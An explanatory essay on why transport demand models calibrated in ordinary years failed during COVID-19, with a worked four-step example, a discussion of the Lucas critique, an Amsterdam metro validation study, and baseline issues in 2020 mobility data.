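# Why transport models calibrated in ordinary conditions can fail in a pandemic

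## How transport models are built and calibrated

A transport model is a computer program that estimates how many trips people make in an area, where they go, how they travel and which roads or services they use. Governments run such models before they build a road or a railway, and operators use simpler ones to plan next week's buses. Modellers fit a model to counts or surveys of travel, nearly always from an ordinary year, and then change its inputs to estimate travel that nobody has observed yet. When many governments closed schools and workplaces in March 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19, travel changed within days, and the agencies that had to plan for it had models fitted to earlier years. How such a model responds to a shock depends on which quantities it computes and which its builders fix in advance.

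The most common transport model in planning is the four-step model, which American planners first ran for Detroit and Chicago in the 1950s. It calculates, in order, how many trips people make, where they go, which mode they use (car, bus, train, bicycle or foot) and which route they take. Agent-based models simulate individual travellers. Time-series models extrapolate from past counts without representing travellers.

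### One small town in four steps

Britain's official modelling guidance goes by the name TAG, for Transport Analysis Guidance. One part of it, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M4 Forecasting and Uncertainty* (2025), has an example of a place with 10,000 households and 5,000 jobs. Put 6,000 of the households in a district called Northside and 4,000 in Southside, with 3,000 jobs in the centre and 2,000 in a business park, and the result is a town small enough to model by hand. (Every other number for the town is invented, and nobody commutes in or out.)

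The first step is trip generation. A trip rate is the average number of trips per person or household in a given period, usually calculated separately for each trip purpose. Suppose a survey finds 0.45 trips to work per household on a working day. Northside then produces 2,700 trips and Southside 1,800. If each job attracts 0.9 trips, the centre draws 2,700 and the business park 1,800. Real models use more rates. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M1.1 Principles of Modelling and Forecasting* (2024) requires separate treatment of at least commuting, employers' business and other trips. The department takes its national rates from a household travel survey.

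Next comes trip distribution, which joins homes to workplaces in an origin-destination table. A common formula is

$$T_{ij} = a_i\, b_j\, O_i\, D_j\, e^{-\beta c_{ij}}$$

where $O_i$ is the number of trips leaving district $i$, $D_j$ the number arriving in district $j$, and $c_{ij}$ the cost of travel between them. "Cost" here means generalised cost: time, money and inconvenience in a single unit, with money converted to minutes through an estimate of what people will pay to save time. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly cost puts people off. The factors $a_i$ and $b_j$ make the rows and columns add up, and a computer finds them by scaling the rows, then the columns, then the rows again until both fit. In the town, a trip from Northside to the centre or from Southside to the business park costs 19 minutes, and the two cross-town trips cost 24. With $\beta$ at 0.07 per minute the table,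 rounded, is:

| Trips to work per day | Centre | Business park | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 1,800 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Southside | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Total | 2,700 | 1,800 | 4,500 |

If cost made no difference, only 1,620 people would go from Northside to the centre.

The third step, mode choice, divides those 1,800 trips between car and bus. Nearly all models use some version of the logit formula:

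$$P_{car} = \frac{e^{V_{car}}}{e^{V_{car}} + e^{V_{bus}}}, \qquad V_{car} = -\lambda c_{car}, \qquad V_{bus} = k - \lambda c_{bus}$$

$V$ measures how attractive a mode is, and $\lambda$ measures how sensitive travellers are to its cost. Suppose the car has a cost of 20 minutes, the bus has a cost of 30, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. On cost alone, 73% of people would drive, but in the survey 90% do. The mode constant, $k$, closes this gap. It represents the average effect of everything about a mode that the model does not measure, such as a wet bus stop, a missed connection, or the convenience of having a car already in the drive. Setting $k$ to −1.2 for the bus brings the car share to 90%. Since one minute is worth 0.1, this is equivalent to adding 12 minutes to every bus trip. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M2.1 Variable Demand Modelling* (May 2024) notes that models which compute travel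 from scratch usually need such constants to fit the observed data, and that the constants can be hard to explain.

If half the town's buses are painted blue and entered in the model as a new mode, the logit formula raises the predicted bus share from 10% to 18%, even though nobody has gained a new way to travel. Modellers avoid this by nesting the choices, which means first splitting trips between car and public transport, then splitting the public transport trips among its services.

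The last step assigns trips to routes. The 1,620 people who drive from Northside to the centre travel in 1,500 cars, at an average of 1.08 people per car, and two-thirds of the cars set out in the busiest hour. These 1,000 cars can take the main road, which takes 11 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, or the ring road, which takes 13 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. If everyone takes the main road, the trip lasts 21 minutes, while the empty ring road would take only 13. Drivers therefore switch until 600 are on the main road and 400 are on the ring road, when both routes take 17 minutes and nobody can save time by switching. This balance is called Wardrop equilibrium, after the engineer John Glen Wardrop, and modellers aim for it in nearly all highway assignment.

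The travel times from assignment feed back into the earlier steps. The 17-minute drive, plus fuel and parking worth 3 minutes, matches the 20 minutes assumed in the mode-choice step, so the town's model is in equilibrium. If the drive had taken longer, the modeller would have put the new cost into the earlier steps and repeated the round until the numbers stopped changing. The 19 minutes in the distribution step come from the same loop. They combine the car and bus costs through the "log-sum", $-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(e^{V_{car}} + e^{V_{bus}})$, which is 18.9.

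Some models depart from the textbook order of the steps. The Department for Transport ranks choices by their sensitivity to cost, with the least sensitive first. In the British models that supply its illustrative values, people change mode less readily than destination, so mode choice comes before distribution.

### Simulated people and extrapolated counts

The four-step model counts a Northside commuter only as part of a total in a table, whereas an agent-based model simulates each traveller individually. The agent-based model starts from a synthetic population, a list of invented people whose ages, incomes, households and home districts add up to the census totals. Each agent has a plan for the day that sets out activities, times and modes, such as travelling from home to the school gate, the office, a shop and home again. The model simulates all the plans together on a shared network,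 so the queues agents cause also delay them. It then scores each plan, usually adding to the score for time spent at activities and subtracting for time spent travelling or arriving late. Before the next run, some agents return to a plan that scored well and others try a variation, perhaps leaving earlier or taking the train. After many rounds, few agents can find a better plan, which is roughly Wardrop's balance extended from routes to whole days.

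This procedure comes from MATSim, an open-source program. *BEAM* (Laarabi, Needell and colleagues, 2023) builds on it to simulate New York City's five boroughs and nine surrounding counties, which have about 13 million inhabitants. Its agents also make decisions during the simulated day, for instance when they look for parking or a hired ride. The baseline was a typical weekday.

Some questions are easier to pose in a model that simulates individual people, or agents. An activity-based model, which works out people's activities and derives their travel from them, can include working from home as a personal choice. The Department for Transport points out that in the four-step model, the analyst has to enter it by hand as a lower trip rate.

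Time-series models need far less information. Road Data Services' *Willoughby ATC, London Road* (2024) gives hourly counts of northbound vehicles at Willoughby, an English village, for one week in May 2024. Between 7 and 8 on Tuesday morning, 386 vehicles passed. The simplest forecast for the same hour next Tuesday is 386. A slightly better method reduces the effect of chance by averaging the latest count with the old forecast. If the old forecast for Tuesday was 370, the new one might take 30% of the latest count and 70% of the old forecast, which gives about 375. More elaborate methods, up to neural networks, use the data to estimate how much weight to put on the last hour, the same hour yesterday and the same hour a week ago. A time-series model can forecast next Tuesday's traffic very well, but in its plain form it can't estimate the effect of a new bridge, because it contains no population,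 fares or roads.

### Fitting the model and checking it

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its outputs match observed travel. In the town that meant choosing $\beta$, $\lambda$ and the bus constant. Modellers measure the match with statistics such as the GEH, named after Geoffrey E. Havers. For a modelled hourly flow $M$ and an hourly count $C$, the GEH is $\sqrt{2(M-C)^2/(M+C)}$. If the model puts 600 cars an hour on the main road and a counter records 560, the GEH is 1.7. Modellers commonly accept values under 5.

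Different parameter values can match the observed data equally well, though. With $\lambda$ at 0.05 and a bus constant of −1.7, the town's model gives the same 90% car share as before. But if the car trip takes ten minutes longer, the car share falls to 77% with the original parameters and 85% with the new ones. British modellers therefore also run "realism tests", in which they raise the fuel price in the model, for example, and check that car travel falls by about as much as other evidence suggests.

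Validation means checking a calibrated model against observations that were not used to calibrate it. Laarabi and colleagues calibrated their New York model to the shares of modes and activities in a national household travel survey, then compared its ridership with transit agencies' average daily figures for 2019. Practice is often less rigorous. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Review of Calibration Methodologies* cites a 2011 survey of practitioners in which 19% did not calibrate their models. It also describes a simulation of 160 intersections that fitted its calibration data closely but passed validation only in part; the modellers suspected that demand had differed between seasons. The National Academies' *Shortcomings of Current Forecasting Processes*, an older review of American metropolitan practice, found that validation might rest almost entirely on traffic counts, which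 don't show who was in the car, why they were travelling, or how far they were going.

A model is calibrated to reproduce travel in a particular year, called the base year, and its forecasts start from that year. It usually represents an average weekday, divided into a morning peak, an evening peak and the hours around them. At Willoughby, the count for the hour to 8 a.m. averages 377 from Monday to Friday, 110 on Saturday and 57 on Sunday. The seven-day average is 293, well below the weekday average and well above both weekend figures, so a planner who wants to know whether a junction will jam needs the weekday figure.

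The weekday should also fall in a "neutral" period, when nothing unusual disturbs travel. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M1.2 Data Sources and Surveys* (2024) advises surveyors to avoid school holidays, the weeks around Easter and Christmas, the whole week of a public holiday and the Thursday or Friday before it. That advice would rule out the Friday of the Willoughby counts, because the following Monday was a public holiday. On that Friday 322 vehicles passed between 1 and 2 p.m., against 230 on the Wednesday, but one week of data cannot show whether the coming holiday caused the difference or Fridays are usually busier. In Northern Ireland, the Department for Infrastructure's *Process map for data selection* lists April, June and November as neutral months, with substitutes for each. Under NYC DOT's *Transportation data collection memo*, analysts in New York City may compare a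 week in an embargo period with the same week of another year but should not use it to establish typical conditions.

The convention is reasonable because surveys are expensive, a peak-hour model cannot represent every day of the year, and two road schemes are comparable only if their models describe the same sort of day. Analysts estimate a year's benefits by multiplying the modelled day's benefits by "annualisation factors", which they derive from long-running counts.

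### What a forecast changes and what it keeps

In the department's example the place grows to 12,000 households and 6,000 jobs between 2010 and 2025. If every district of the town grows by the same fifth and people keep their workplaces in the same proportions, the forecast for Northside to the centre looks like this:

| | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Households in the town | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Jobs in the town | 5,000 | 6,000 |
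| Trips to work per household | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Share of car trips in the busiest hour | two-thirds | two-thirds |
| Sensitivity of mode choice to cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bus constant | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Cars in the busiest hour | 1,000 | about 1,190 |
| Minutes on the road | 17 | just under 18 |
| Car share | 90% | 89% |

Growth alone would put 1,200 cars on the road. The extra congestion sends a few of their drivers to the bus.

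Besides population and jobs, a modeller would normally change incomes, fuel prices, fares, and the roads and services expected to exist by 2025. In the simple growth factors that the Department for Transport supplies for models without a demand response, a 10% rise in fuel costs cuts car travel by about 2.5%, and a 10% rise in income per car-owning household adds about 2%. Rising incomes also raise the value people put on their time, so money matters less relative to time in their travel choices. The modeller normally holds behaviour constant: the trip rate for each type of person, the mode constants, the sensitivity to time and cost, and the split of travel over the day. The Department for Transport acknowledges that time-of-day factors may change in reality but calls holding them constant "usually acceptable practice". According to FHWA, American states similarly calibrate their traffic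 tools to existing conditions and keep the settings when they enter future demand. Behaviour that was steady across ordinary years may not remain so in a shock.

Forecasts also retain much of the base year's travel pattern. British guidance prefers incremental models, which take the observed table of trips and apply only the change that the model computes. If surveys found 1,700 trips from Northside to the centre in the base year, and the model gives 1,800 for that year and 2,160 for 2025, the 2025 forecast is 1,700 × 2,160 / 1,800, or 2,040. This method keeps the town's peculiarities in the forecast, including those that no formula explains.

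How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. A bus operator planning next week can assume that nearly everything about the town will stay the same. Recent counts already reflect every cause, known or unknown, and the operator sees within days how wrong the forecast was. A road or railway needs forecasts for its opening year and at least one much later year. The population and jobs data behind British forecasts run to 2061. New counts come too late to correct such a forecast, so its accuracy depends on its assumptions about people, prices and behaviour. Planners run the model with and without the scheme and decide mainly on the difference. The National Academies consider that difference more reliable than either forecast, because an error about the economy or the population affects both alike.

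Long-range forecasts are rarely tested against what happened. The National Academies report one test from Sacramento, where the researcher Caroline Rodier ran the region's 1991 model for the year 2000. Using the region's actual 2000 population and jobs, the model underestimated trips by 6% and overestimated distance driven by 6%. Using planners' 1991 projections, which overstated households by 8% and jobs by 9%, it overestimated trips by 2% and distance driven by 12%.

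## Why a good fit in ordinary years does not carry over

Over the nine years of the Sacramento test, people moved house, changed jobs and bought cars, but nobody shut the region's schools and offices for months, and probably few travellers avoided buses for fear of infection. A model can perform well over such a period without accounting for closures or infection.

To see what goes wrong afterwards, write travel as

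$$y = f(x, z; \theta)$$

Here $y$ is observed travel, such as bus trips per day. The causes in $x$, such as income, car ownership and travel time, differed between people or places in the calibration data. The causes in $z$ hardly differed, because in an ordinary year nearly everyone is free to go out, the risk of catching a serious disease on a train is low for everybody, and most employers expect their staff to turn up. Calibration sets the parameters, $\theta$, by comparing people who face different values of $x$. It cannot estimate the effects of $z$ this way, because nearly everyone in the data faced the same values of $z$.

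### A cause that never varied

In the town's model the bus has a constant, $k$, of −1.2. Suppose infection risk also puts people off, so that the true formula for the attractiveness of the bus is

$$V_{bus} = k_0 - \gamma z - \lambda c_{bus}$$

with $z$ running from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ measuring how strongly people react to it. Suppose too that in the survey year everyone faces a risk of 0.1, from colds and flu. The survey then reveals only the sum $k_0 - 0.1\gamma$, which has to equal −1.2. Any number of pairs will do:

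| Reaction to risk, $\gamma$ | Remaining constant, $k_0$ | Bus share in the survey year ($z$ = 0.1) | Bus share in a pandemic ($z$ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | −1.1 | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | −0.7 | 10% | 0.1% |

All three rows fit the survey equally well, so no measure of fit can distinguish them. Interviewing ten times as many households in the same year would give a more precise estimate of $k$ but would not help estimate $\gamma$. The usual model omits $\gamma$, which is equivalent to choosing the top row.

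A little variation in $z$ doesn't help much. In a simple linear regression, the standard error of the predicted effect when $z$ jumps by $\Delta z$ is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{\Delta z}{s_z}$$

where $\sigma$ is the unexplained scatter, $n$ the number of observations and $s_z$ the standard deviation of $z$ in the data. If risk normally varies by 0.01 and then jumps by 0.9, the second factor is 90. An analyst would need 8,100 times as many observations to predict that jump as precisely as an ordinary wobble of 0.01, and even this assumes that the response follows a straight line all the way up.

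Practitioners knew this problem from more everyday cases. The Federal Highway Administration's *Improving Existing Travel Models and Forecasting Processes* (2013) points out that in a city with a flat transit fare, a survey of actual trips cannot show how sensitive riders are to fares. Because everyone pays the same, riders could be very sensitive to fares without the survey showing it.

The same paper has an example of a cause that did vary, but over too narrow a range. In a hypothetical city, parking costs between nothing and $5 a day, and transit's share of trips rises with the price, up to 30%. A logit curve fits these points well. But expensive parking is also a sign of a dense, busy centre. If the price rose above $5 without the centre getting busier, the curve would predict an increase in transit use that would not happen. The Federal Highway Administration advises analysts who must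 use such extreme values to present the result as a separate scenario and warn that it is speculative.

### Marschak's tax and Lucas's critique

In 1953 the economist Jacob Marschak asked how to forecast the effect of a tax that no government had yet levied. James Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, describes Marschak's solution. To a buyer, the tax is just a higher price, $P(1+\tau)$, where $P$ is what the seller receives and $\tau$ is the tax rate, and prices have varied before. So the analyst estimates from past prices how supply and demand respond, adds the tax to the price buyers pay, and solves for the new equilibrium. Heckman stresses that the analyst must both know how people respond and be able to link the new policy to something that has already varied.

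A road toll in the town meets both conditions. The town has never had one, but its drivers already pay for fuel and parking. A toll worth five minutes raises the cost of the car trip from 20 minutes to 25, and the formula lowers the car share from 90% to about 85%, before accounting for any reduction in congestion. A stay-at-home order can't be converted into minutes this way. Neither can the fear of infection, unless the modeller assumes that people dislike a risky bus in the way they dislike a slow one. Heckman argues that no forecast of a new policy's effect can rest on data if the policy brings a kind of uncertainty that people have never faced.

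Marschak's method takes for granted that people's responses stay put. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that they often don't, because responses depend on expectations, and expectations depend on policy. He was writing about models of national economies. One of his examples, in simplified notation, is

$$Q = Q^* + a(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Output $Q$ rises above its normal level $Q^*$ only when inflation $\pi$ is higher than firms expected ($\pi^e$), because each firm mistakes part of the general rise in prices for a rise in the price of its own product. While firms expect a steady 2%, the term $-a\pi^e$ is constant, and a statistician who compares output with inflation finds a dependable trade-off between them. If a government then tries to raise output by holding inflation at 6%, firms come to expect 6% and output returns to $Q^*$. The trade-off fails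 even if the statistician estimated $a$ perfectly, because the estimated constant included $-a\pi^e$, which changed when firms' expectations did. The town's bus constant includes the risk of infection in the same way.

Lucas concludes that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". He credits Marschak and others with anticipating most of the criticism.

He also explains why a good forecasting record does not answer his criticism. When forecasters of the time saw their errors run in one direction, they shifted the equation's intercept by the average error. This worked well. The forecasts that the Wharton model's operators issued were more accurate than those from the model as published. But the adjustment tracks drift in the intercept whatever its cause, so its success is no evidence about a policy that nobody has tried. The same applies to a bus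 operator who corrects next week's forecast by last week's error.

Lucas also noticed that these forecasters rarely checked their models against the figures for 1929 to 1946, although by their own theory extreme observations are the most informative. Transport surveyors similarly keep to neutral weeks and avoid school holidays, so they leave out some of the few days in an ordinary year when part of $z$ changes.

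Marschak's simpler point, that the model needs some past variation to work from, probably explains more of the collapse in travel during a pandemic than the critique does, and probably most of it, because a pupil whose school has closed stays at home whatever anybody expects. Expectations matter more for slower decisions. A household that expects three weeks of restrictions will wait them out, while one that expects two years may buy a car, and its members may then not return to the bus when the restrictions end.

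The evidence for Lucas's own claim is also weaker than its fame suggests. Heckman calls it controversial whether policy changes caused the drift in economic models, but he has no doubt that the supply shocks of the 1970s disrupted them. This somewhat helps the argument here, since a pandemic is more like an oil shock than a new monetary rule. A more serious limitation is that Lucas compares a settled state before the change with a settled state after it, whereas transport agencies in the spring of 2020 were between the two.

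### Five ways to fail

The simplest reason for a forecast to fail is that one of the model's inputs has the wrong value. For example, planners may have expected 12,000 households in the town, but builders finished only 11,000 homes. Entering the correct value removes this kind of error completely, as long as that value lies within the range of the calibration data.

Updated inputs can also account for much of a change in supply. If the operator runs a bus every 20 minutes instead of every 10, the average wait grows by five minutes. The modeller raises the generalised cost of the bus from 30 to 35, and its predicted share falls from 10% to about 6%. A capacity limit is harder to represent. Suppose 120 people want to take the bus in the busiest hour, but distancing rules allow only 15 passengers on each of six buses. The town's model has no capacity constraint, so it assigns all 120 people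 to 90 places, and changing the inputs can't correct this unless someone adds the constraint. Operators may also cut services because passengers have disappeared, in which case the fall in demand causes the fall in supply. The Federal Highway Administration describes a similar problem in ordinary conditions. Planners schedule frequent services where demand is high, so a model that doesn't account for this overstates how many riders a frequent service attracts.

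Updating a model's inputs to reflect changed options can produce nonsense. Suppose the business park closes and the modeller sets its jobs to zero. According to the same paper, many models adjust the number of trips that arrive to match the number that set out. Households in the town still produce 4,500 trips to work, so the model sends all of them to the centre, which has 3,000 jobs. The modeller also has to lower the trip rate by hand, using a new rate from outside the model.

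The town's model never included working from home as an option. If the modeller adds it to the logit formula as a "mode" with a travel time of zero minutes, the model predicts that 87% of commuters will choose it. That share is far too high for an ordinary year, so the modeller has to add a constant to lower it, and that constant then determines the predicted share. A new metro line is less of a problem because travellers have already experienced its features, such as travel time, waits and changes of train.

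Data on a cause cannot improve a model's forecasts if the model omits that cause. The town's model has no term for infection risk, so even a perfect daily record of infections would not change its forecasts. Someone would have to add the term and then find data in which infection risk varied.

Changed parameters need new data too, and they are easy to confuse with a missing cause. Suppose people fear the bus more the longer they sit on it. The true formula then contains $-(\lambda + \rho z)c_{bus}$, where $z$ is infection risk and $\rho$ is for the extra fear per minute. A modeller who leaves out $z$ will find that the sensitivity to bus time has risen from 0.1 to, say, 0.13, as if tastes had changed. Heckman notes more generally that when a model omits a variable, its parameters will seem unstable whenever the distribution of the causes shifts. If infection risk explains the rise, the parameter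 should return to 0.1 as the risk fades, whereas a real change of taste could last.

### The same ridership from different causes

A single count of passengers cannot show which of these failures has occurred. Take a larger city where transit (buses and trains) has 40% of trips and cars have the other 60%. A pandemic arrives, half of all trips vanish, and fear lowers transit's $V$ by 1. Before the pandemic the odds of choosing transit were 40 to 60, or 0.667. In a logit model, a drop of 1 in $V$ multiplies the odds by $e^{-1}$, or 0.368, which gives 0.245. The new share is

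$$\frac{0.245}{1 + 0.245} = 19.7\%$$

For every 100 trips people used to make, they now make 50. About 10 of those are on transit, down from 40, so transit ridership is at about 25% of normal.

Suppose instead that there is no fear, and both modes lose 75% of their trips. Ridership is again at 25% of normal. A modeller could also reproduce that figure by keeping the number of trips fixed and lowering the transit constant by 1.8.

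| Trips lost | Drop in transit's $V$ | Transit ridership | Car trips | Transit ridership once all trips return, if the drop in $V$ lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 1 | 25% | 67% | 49% |
| none | 1.8 | 25% | 150% | 25% |

The last three columns are percentages of the normal level. The rows lead to a full recovery, half a recovery or none, but an agency that looks only at its ticket-gate counts can't tell them apart, even if it has adjusted its model to match those counts exactly.

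Car counts show whether people are making fewer trips, avoiding transit, or both. If the counters show 67% of normal traffic, half the trips have gone and something has put people off transit, though not necessarily fear. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 per minute, ten more minutes of waiting would also lower $V$ by 1. If the timetable shows that service cuts have added five minutes to the average wait, they explain half of that drop.

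Car counts are also weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the table assumes that all travellers lose the same share of their trips. Suppose instead that office workers make half the city's trips and use transit for 70% of them, while everyone else uses transit for 10%. Transit's overall share is still 40%. If 84% of the office workers' trips vanish and 16% of everyone else's, ridership falls to 25% of normal and car trips to 67%, even though nobody is avoiding transit out of fear. Both counts match those of the frightened city, but here all of the ridership returns when the office workers do. Telling the two cities apart requires data on how the office workers who still travel are travelling.

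Matching the total amount of travel is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate again. *Post-COVID Travel Patterns for Policy Calibration* (2026), from California's transport department, Caltrans, puts total driving slightly above its 2019 level, even though remote work is two to three times as common and traffic peaks are flatter.

### A forecast that survived a new metro line

A model fitted before a major change to a transport network can sometimes predict travel after it. In July 2018 Amsterdam opened a north-south metro line through its old centre and rearranged its buses and trams around it. Dixit, Cats and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data*, fitted a model of passengers' route choices to five weeks of smart card records from before the opening, then used it to predict the choices in six weeks of records from afterwards.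 The samples contained 382,295 morning peak journeys from before the opening and 563,210 from after.

A new model of the same form, fitted directly to the later records, served as a benchmark. The old model predicted the right route for 71.5% of journeys, within 1% of the new model's result. Its average error was 45 journeys per route, compared with 43 for the new model, and its predicted shares for combinations of bus, tram and metro were off by an average of 0.3%. For flows between neighbouring stops, its error was about 9% larger than the new model's.

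The parameters were less stable than the predictions. The mode constants changed most between the two periods. The weight that passengers put on roundabout routes grew by 45%, and most of the other parameters changed by about 10% or less. With so many journeys, even small changes are statistically significant, and only three parameters showed no significant change. The model still predicted well, perhaps because some of the changes offset others, but Dixit and colleagues warn against reading such parameters as measures of what passengers value.

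The model's fit before the opening was a poor guide to its performance afterwards. Allowing for overlap between routes made the model fit the earlier records clearly better, but did not improve its predictions of the later ones overall.

The forecast worked partly because Amsterdam already had metro lines, so the earlier records included people choosing between metro, tram and bus. The new line offered familiar things in new amounts, as in Marschak's tax example. The researchers also supplied the journeys that people actually made after the opening and the routes then in use, so the model had to predict only which route each passenger would take. A planner forecasting in 2017 would have had to guess those journeys and routes. Everything in $z$ also stayed the same. Because the test took the number of journeys as given, it would not have detected the change if half the passengers had stopped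 travelling.

Even in Amsterdam, the researchers could not separate the effect of cost from the effect of a roundabout route. Fares there depend on the distance travelled, whatever the mode, so between any two places a more roundabout route always costs more. The researchers therefore left cost out as a separate variable.

A review cited by Dixit and colleagues found that only 4% of academic transport papers from 2014 to 2018 tested a model outside the setting it was estimated for.

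### The modellers' defence

On 26 March 2020, within days of the first lockdowns, the forecaster Luis Willumsen (2020) compared transport models with epidemic models in *Does COVID-19 change our view of models?* and asked whether transport models were more than assumptions expressed in mathematics. He first answered that they were, because modellers had spent many years calibrating them to real data, but then he doubted it. He thought that trip generation would have to change, along with the trends behind leisure and business travel and some parameters, including mode constants. Modellers take most of these quantities from past data and carry them forward, so calibration could not show that they would still hold.

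Two weeks later, the transport planner Tom van Vuren (2020) took a firmer position in *What can transport models learn from COVID-19?* Governments were relying on epidemic models despite uncertainty about their form, parameters and inputs, and he saw this as proof of how much models matter in a crisis. He also argued that updating a model when new insights arrive should not count as a failure. Browne's *Modelling a crisis, learning the lessons* includes a longer version, in which van Vuren argues that any debate about a forecast should start with its assumptions and only then turn to the model. He writes that forecasts made before 2020 would inevitably turn out wrong, and asks whether the errors came from the models or the assumed inputs.

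If Rodier's Sacramento test were repeated for April 2020, most of the forecast error would probably remain even with the true inputs. Those inputs would include about as many households as in February and cheaper fuel, since the oil price had collapsed. Cheaper fuel means more driving under the British growth factors, so correcting the fuel price would have raised the traffic forecast even though the roads were empty. True timetables would have improved the transit forecast.

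The defence is stronger if it is limited to conditional forecasts. If the modeller assumes that three-quarters of the town's car trips disappear, cutting traffic in the busiest hour from 1,000 cars to 250, the model predicts that a 17-minute drive will take just over 13 minutes. Planners can use that result, but the modeller supplied the fall in trips, so the model does not predict how far travel will fall. If the actual fall is different, the modeller can always say that the assumption was wrong and the model was fine.

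Van Vuren also argues that modellers can rebuild a model when the facts change, and he has a good precedent. Early in his career, all road forecasts came from models that contained only cars and routes. Academics already had models that allowed for changes of mode, destination and departure time, but practical models began to do so only after new roads had visibly generated new traffic. This shows that structured models can be repaired, but the repair came after the forecasts had failed and needed data from that failure.

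Calibrating to those data during a pandemic can repeat the original mistake, with $z$ fixed at a different value. The consultancy Veitch Lister's *How do you forecast travel in a post-COVID world?* considers a model whose base year is 2021, a year of lockdowns in Australia. Such a model might predict that in 2041 people in Sydney and Melbourne would mostly stay at home, leaving roads and trains largely empty. Van Vuren's firm, Mott MacDonald, kept 2019 as the base year and tested different levels of home working as assumptions in the forecast. Modellers in New York did refit a simulation during the pandemic, and a later section discusses the results.

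The defenders and critics of the models disagree less than they seem to. Van Vuren accepts that modelling cannot establish whether the empty roads and extra cyclists of 2020 would last, but wants to use models to work out which measures might make them last. Polzin, Batur and Pendyala criticise the tools much more strongly in *Sustaining the Relevance of Transportation Planning and Forecasting in a Fast-Changing World*, saying that they rely on static assumptions and historical trends. But they also expect models to remain useful for testing scenarios, and doubt them as forecasts where nobody can predict the main inputs with confidence. Neither side could estimate the missing effects in 2020. Willumsen had urged his colleagues to start collecting data while the pandemic was still under way, and later warned, as TransportXtra reported, that it would take many months to establish a baseline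 for reliable new forecasts.

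## Weekly and seasonal cycles in pandemic travel data

Willumsen urged collecting data during the pandemic, but measuring how far travel had fallen also required a reference level, either an earlier count or an estimate for an ordinary year. Suppose a road carries 100 cars an hour in winter and normally carries 15% more in July. If a counter recorded 100 cars an hour in July 2020, traffic would look fully recovered compared with winter, but it would be 13% below the usual July level of 115.

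### A few weeks of winter as the norm

Google and Apple both published travel data in 2020 that measured changes against a winter baseline. Google counted visits to workplaces, shops, parks and stations by users who had switched on their phones' location history, and estimated how long they spent at home. It compared each day with the median for the same weekday between 3 January and 6 February 2020. Each type of place in each region therefore had seven reference values, which Google never updated. Google told users that these values did not account for the seasons, and gave the example of parks, which get more visitors as the weather improves. A park with twice as many visitors in June 2020 as in January may still have had fewer than it usually does in June.

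Google's *Calibrate your region* asks users to consider the season and any public holidays in the reference weeks. In Australia, January is summer and many office workers take leave, so the workplace reference is probably too low, which makes the later fall in office visits look smaller than it was.

Using a separate norm for each day of the week removes the ordinary weekly cycle, but readers can still misread the result. Few people go to the office on a Sunday, so few can stop going. Google warns in *Understand the data* that a smaller fall at the weekend does not mean that more people are working then than on weekdays. It also advises users to mark public holidays first, because a holiday can look like a response to the virus. Percentage changes in time at home are not directly comparable with those in visits. People who work eight hours a day already spend up to 16 at home, so if 60% of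 them stay at home all day, workplace visits fall by 60% while average time at home rises by only 30%.

Apple counted requests for directions in its Maps app and compared each day's total with that of Monday 13 January 2020. In a note reproduced in Wolfram Cloud's *Apple Mobility Trends Data Visualization*, Apple said the rise in many places since that day was consistent with normal seasonal use, and advised users to correct for the day of the week. Apple's days ran from midnight to midnight Pacific time, which is usually 9 a.m. to 9 a.m. in Germany, so requests made there during Tuesday's early commute were counted under Monday.

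Requests for directions also differ from trips. Healy (2020), in *Apple's COVID Mobility Data*, points out that New Yorkers know their way to work, so requests can rise at weekends, when people are looking for restaurants, even if total travel falls. He also noticed a jump in public transport requests on 17 February 2020 in several German and French cities. He considered football matches and school holidays as explanations before somebody pointed out that Apple had started offering public transport directions in many European cities that day. According to Google's *Mobility Report CSV Documentation*, a change of method may also have shifted Google's figures for some regions up or down from mid-April 2020, when many of those regions were under restrictions.

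Neither company published figures for 2019, so nobody could work out an ordinary year's pattern from the same data.

### Britain's daily statistics and the year-earlier comparison

The British government published daily figures for each mode in one table, but the reference level depended on the mode. The method note for the Department for Transport's *Domestic transport use by mode* lists them:

| Mode | Reference level |
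|---|---|
| Road traffic | Same weekday, first week of February 2020 |
| Rail | Equivalent week of 2019 |
| London Underground and London buses | Equivalent day of 2019 |
| Buses outside London | Same weekday, third week of January 2020 |
| Cycling in England | Same weekday, first week of March 2020 |

If road traffic in July is normally 15% above its winter level and rail use is the same in both seasons, the table could show roads at 100 and rail at 87 in July 2020 when both were 13% below their normal July. The department notes that ordinary road traffic can vary by 20% either way over the year. *Traffic ahead of other modes in post-Covid recovery* (Huseyin, 2023) reports weekday traffic at 92–96% of the February 2020 level from 10 January to 13 February 2023, but at 73–96% over the preceding four weeks of December and New Year, a dip probably due mostly to Christmas.

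Comparing traffic with the same week of an earlier year removes most of the seasonal effect but ignores growth. If traffic had been growing by 1% a year, the 2019 count would be about 3% too low as a norm for 2022. The earlier year must also have been ordinary. Suppose a bus route had 100 passengers in April 2019, 25 in April 2020 and 50 in April 2021. Its 2021 ridership is double the previous year's but half that of 2019. To avoid comparing with a pandemic year, Transport Scotland switched its figures for concessionary bus travel to a 2019 reference in March 2021, according to its *COVID-19 Transport Trend Data*. The navigation company TomTom compares whole years with 2019, according to *Here's why TomTom's Traffic Index doesn't 'adjust' for coronavirus lockdowns* (Beedham, 2022). A whole-year average covers every season but cannot show when traffic fell.

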